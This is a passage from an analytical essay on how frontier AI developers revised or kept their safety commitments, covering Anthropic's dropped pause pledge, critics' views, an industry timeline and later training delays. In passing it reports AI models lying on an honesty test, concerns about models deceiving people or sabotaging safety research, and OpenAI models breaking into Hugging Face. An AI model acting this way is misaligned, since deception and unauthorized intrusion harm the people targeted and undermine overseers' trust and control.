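Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he thought the old promise was doing harm. If staff decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him on the "enormous amount of pressure" this created to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions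 as a result. But if staff felt this pressure at the company with the strongest reputation for safety, staff elsewhere may too.

Karnofsky also answered the charge that Anthropic was signalling a race to the bottom by being the first to give up openly. He argued that a rigid promise distorts planning in a company where many people sincerely want to reduce risk, and that a company that made the promise only to look good will keep it only until it starts to matter. He concluded that the promise wasn't worth preserving in either case. In terms of the earlier formula, he was saying that *b* is already high for the second kind of company, so Anthropic's example adds little.

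Karnofsky left out companies in between, where managers are undecided and safety staff might win an argument by pointing to what Anthropic does. The earlier arithmetic suggested that an example can do more harm through hesitant companies like these than through reckless ones. Karnofsky didn't believe that any leading developer would slow down much on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, there is little restraint at other companies for Anthropic's example to weaken. But his argument then depends on a forecast about rivals, and his company benefits if others accept that forecast.

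Anthropic could have waited until a model crossed a threshold and then used its escape clause, which some people thought would usefully alarm the public. Karnofsky expected the evidence of danger to be too ambiguous for that. He thought other developers would learn instead that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient, without consequences. He preferred the example of a company that changes its policy early and on principle.

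That is a reasonable argument about the quality of the example. A company can copy a last-minute exception whenever it has a model it wants to release, but to copy an early revision it has to write and defend a new policy. But an early revision sets its example immediately, even though the exception might never have been needed.

Karnofsky hoped that rivals would copy the new policy, including its regular Risk Reports and its public roadmap of safety goals. He admitted that nothing in the text would stop a company from writing perfunctory reports and roadmaps, but he expected outsiders to compare the documents and press the companies that wrote the worst ones. He had become less hopeful that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and more hopeful that they would match one another's visible practices.

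### What the critics feared

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considered more honest than silently breaking the promise later. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and that this would make future cooperation harder. He expected the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those who wanted to go ahead regardless. He feared that pointing at a worse competitor would become a "basically universal excuse".

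Oliver Habryka, another critic, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company to account. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the revision, agreed that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and he thought this deserved criticism.

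Habryka thus kept blame separate from the decision itself. Holding Anthropic to account could discourage a rival from making promises it doesn't expect to keep, but it could also discourage honest companies from promising anything. Karnofsky worried about the second effect, and thought companies will become afraid to admit mistakes if people treat every loosened commitment as dishonourable.

Other critics disputed that Anthropic could match its rivals' speed and remain the careful actor. One replied to Karnofsky that caution isn't a fixed quality of a company, and that it is reasonable to stop calling a developer careful if it starts moving as fast as a careless one. Another warned that if no company promised to prove its models safe, going ahead without proof would become standard practice.

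Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would alarm people. Crossing a fixed threshold could force a company to stop and everyone else to notice.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the revision and became more positive. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, but then it might fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly, explain why and add other safeguards.

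They were still worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. This would be easier than copying the whole update, because a company can drop a promise to pause quickly, while a detailed risk report takes months and may embarrass the company that publishes it. In March 2026 they found that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

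### Who weakened what, and when

Two organisations have tracked such changes across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares companies' conduct with their published policies, and Gallagher describes its main cases. The table combines both organisations' findings with the earlier changes to escape clauses.

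| Date | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widened its escape clause from extreme emergencies to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Its own addition to the risk would then be small |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements in response to a rival | The rival would lack comparable safeguards |
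| August 2025 | xAI | Released a model that lied in 71.9% of an honesty test, a week after setting a limit of 50% | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |
| Early February 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required | The wording was ambiguous and critics had misread it |
| February 12, 2026 | Google | Updated Gemini's Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations | Evaluations of the underlying model still applied |
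| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its implied pledge to pause alone | Pausing alone wouldn't help, and one company couldn't meet the higher requirements |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Effectively voided earlier pause commitments, according to the index | None in the index's findings |
| By June 2026 | Meta | Retreated from its pause commitments, according to the index | None in the index's findings |

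Five of the eight changes came before Anthropic's February revision, so it can't have caused them. Only the last two could be copies of it, and the index's findings give no date for either. In December 2025 METR still counted Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers with conditions for halting development. They may have weakened those conditions in the following six months, or the institute's reviewers may have judged similar wording more strictly than METR did.

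xAI's case fits the earlier suggestion that the least careful companies don't need an example. It ignored its own limit half a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same test, just inside the limit.

The GPT-5.3-Codex release is the most disputed entry. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as High capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that these safeguards should have included protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53.

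Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, it needed the extra protections only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure such autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

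OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model. Even if that reading was correct, a company sets a poor example when it clarifies a rule on the day the rule would restrict it. This is close to the last-minute exception that Karnofsky hoped Anthropic could avoid, and OpenAI did it nearly three weeks before he published his defence. Rivals could do the same without adopting a new policy or admitting that they had changed anything.

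Google's case also depended on what counted as a new model. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think still ran on the older model, and later that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

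Another alleged breach came after Anthropic's change. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted two outside critics who thought the models had already met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires safeguards even during development. But OpenAI said it had underestimated what the model could do. If so, it didn't realise it was crossing a line and wasn't following Anthropic's example.

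### Copying, shared pressure or drift

In the reasons listed in the table, no company cites another's departure as a precedent. That fails the citation test but doesn't rule out copying. The strongest evidence of influence is in the escape clauses. In 2023 Anthropic's clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in 2024, OpenAI added its own version six months later, and in 2026 Anthropic made most of its stronger protections depend on what others did. Each change gave rivals' conduct more weight. However, METR had recommended such a clause to the whole industry in 2023, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have been following METR rather than each other.

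Anthropic and OpenAI have also both separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher complains that it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers of risk. OpenAI published a separate legal framework in May. OpenAI's lawyers may well have studied Anthropic's solution, but they also faced the same law and had the same reason to keep voluntary promises out of a legally binding document.

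Shared pressure explains more of the changes in the table than imitation does, because it covers those made before February 2026 as well as any made afterwards. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for very expensive training runs, wouldn't tolerate policies that reduced their returns. Their prediction didn't depend on any company setting an example. The players in the AI race experiment also faced pressure to match a rival's unsafe move, even though the move broke no rule.

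Competitive pressure can lead a company to compromise safety even when its rival has broken no safety rule, as happened in the aircraft industry. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. During development, Boeing gave more control over the aircraft to flight software that depended on a single sensor, and two of the modified aircraft crashed.

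*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boeing case to illustrate a third explanation, gradual drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had documented damage to the booster seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage easier to accept, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People can sincerely come to believe that a familiar risk is acceptable, so the process can occur without dishonest managers.

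A company that drifts from a safety norm is mainly repeating its own earlier practice. It releases a model with a gap in its testing, nothing goes wrong, and the next release has the same gap. This can happen without anyone announcing the departure or even noticing it. Deviating openly could slow this drift inside the company, because staff have to recognise the rule before they can explain why they are breaking it. The same explanation could still encourage other developers to copy the deviation.

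Barkett and colleagues admit that the record so far could reflect either drift or sensible learning. They suggest a partial test. If companies are learning, they would revise their policies after new safety evidence. If they are drifting, revisions would follow competitive events, the wording would become more permissive, and clauses about competitors would become more entrenched.

The evidence from recent revisions is mixed. OpenAI announced its 2026 rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in and tightened its monitoring, which looks like learning. Its 2025 clause fits the prediction about competitors. Anthropic's February revision fits both accounts, since the company cited both competition and what it had learned about unreliable thresholds. Companies also write these explanations themselves, and they would rather say they had learned something than admit they had given in to pressure.

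The test can't separate drift from imitation, because a rival's retreat also changes the competition a company faces. A company might weaken its policy after Anthropic's announcement because it found the reasons persuasive, because the announcement made weakening the policy easier to defend, or because it now expected a faster competitor. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if a company used Anthropic's argument even though its own circumstances were different, or if drafts written before Anthropic dropped its pledge showed that the company had planned to keep its own.

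The dates in the table don't support the claim that Anthropic's retreat caused other companies' changes. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was already convinced that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which may turn out to be true of the frameworks' credibility. The index may even have shown rivals that retreating does little harm to a company's standing. It recommended that Anthropic reverse the change but still gave it the highest overall grade, a C+, because the company did comparatively well on many other measures.

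### Nine hours in September

AI companies can also copy caution. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first safety policy, and that some developers later introduced filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy wasn't the only influence, since METR and several governments were also promoting such policies, but it gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a working example.

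A faster response came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

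Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI's successor, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m. All three mentioned Amodei by name, which is much clearer evidence of influence than anything in the table of departures.

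Some developers had already been moving in this direction. The Future of Life Institute found that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. None had offered to stop first. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said California should strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert suggested that a tougher law might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. Politicians were also demanding action, with elections 51 days away.

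Musk's endorsement is the best evidence that the essay changed someone's public position, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman's most expensive decision that weekend was that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This is weaker evidence, because he had already said so in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared.

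Endorsing a slowdown also requires little of a company. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work, and the companies hadn't agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they were really seeking favourable regulation or an electoral advantage.

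A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI, which had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to the story, which The Straits Times published as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by one expense platform, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Three unnamed sources described the possible release, and one said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic declined to comment.

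The report showed that Anthropic, the company calling most prominently for restraint, was also weighing how to respond to a rival. Competitors who read the report had a reason to wait to see what Anthropic did before slowing down themselves. The report didn't say that Anthropic had decided on a release or shortened its tests, and a release wouldn't have contradicted the essay, which asked for slower progress and explicitly not for a halt.

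### The delays that followed

By early December, Anthropic had carried out some of its promises and begun others.

| Step | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holding back the Mythos model for four months | Done, by Amodei's account |
| Stopping some training for several weeks after security incidents | Done |
| Giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's | Begun |
| Moving more than 100 staff to safety work | Begun |
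| Delaying the start of the next model's training from November to January | Under way |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones | Announced as an experiment |

In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported Amodei's statement about Mythos in October. Anthropic's delay of Mythos seems to have come before Amodei's September essay, since the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June. So Anthropic held back a model within months of dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally. Outside pressure sometimes slowed Anthropic too, as when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

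On November 30, Amodei revealed the delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The staff moves, which Constantin reported the same day, are also a real sacrifice, because those people could have been working on more capable models.

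Six weeks is a significant delay if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic slowed down without a rule forcing it to, though his critics can reply that nobody could have relied on this in advance. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to meet that condition.

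Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the November essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted the race to the top because Anthropic, by staying at the front to influence its rivals, also encourages them to build powerful AI faster. He added that job candidates may praise whichever safety practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. If they then repeat this to the companies they turned down, those companies may copy a practice that mattered less to recruits than the companies believe.

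On December 5 the training delay had been public for only five days, too soon to expect rivals to match it. A matching delay would also be hard to verify, because outsiders rarely know when a company had planned to start training its next model. A company could announce a delay it needed anyway because its chips or data weren't ready. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could check Anthropic's training dates, but not a competitor's unless that competitor lets them in too.
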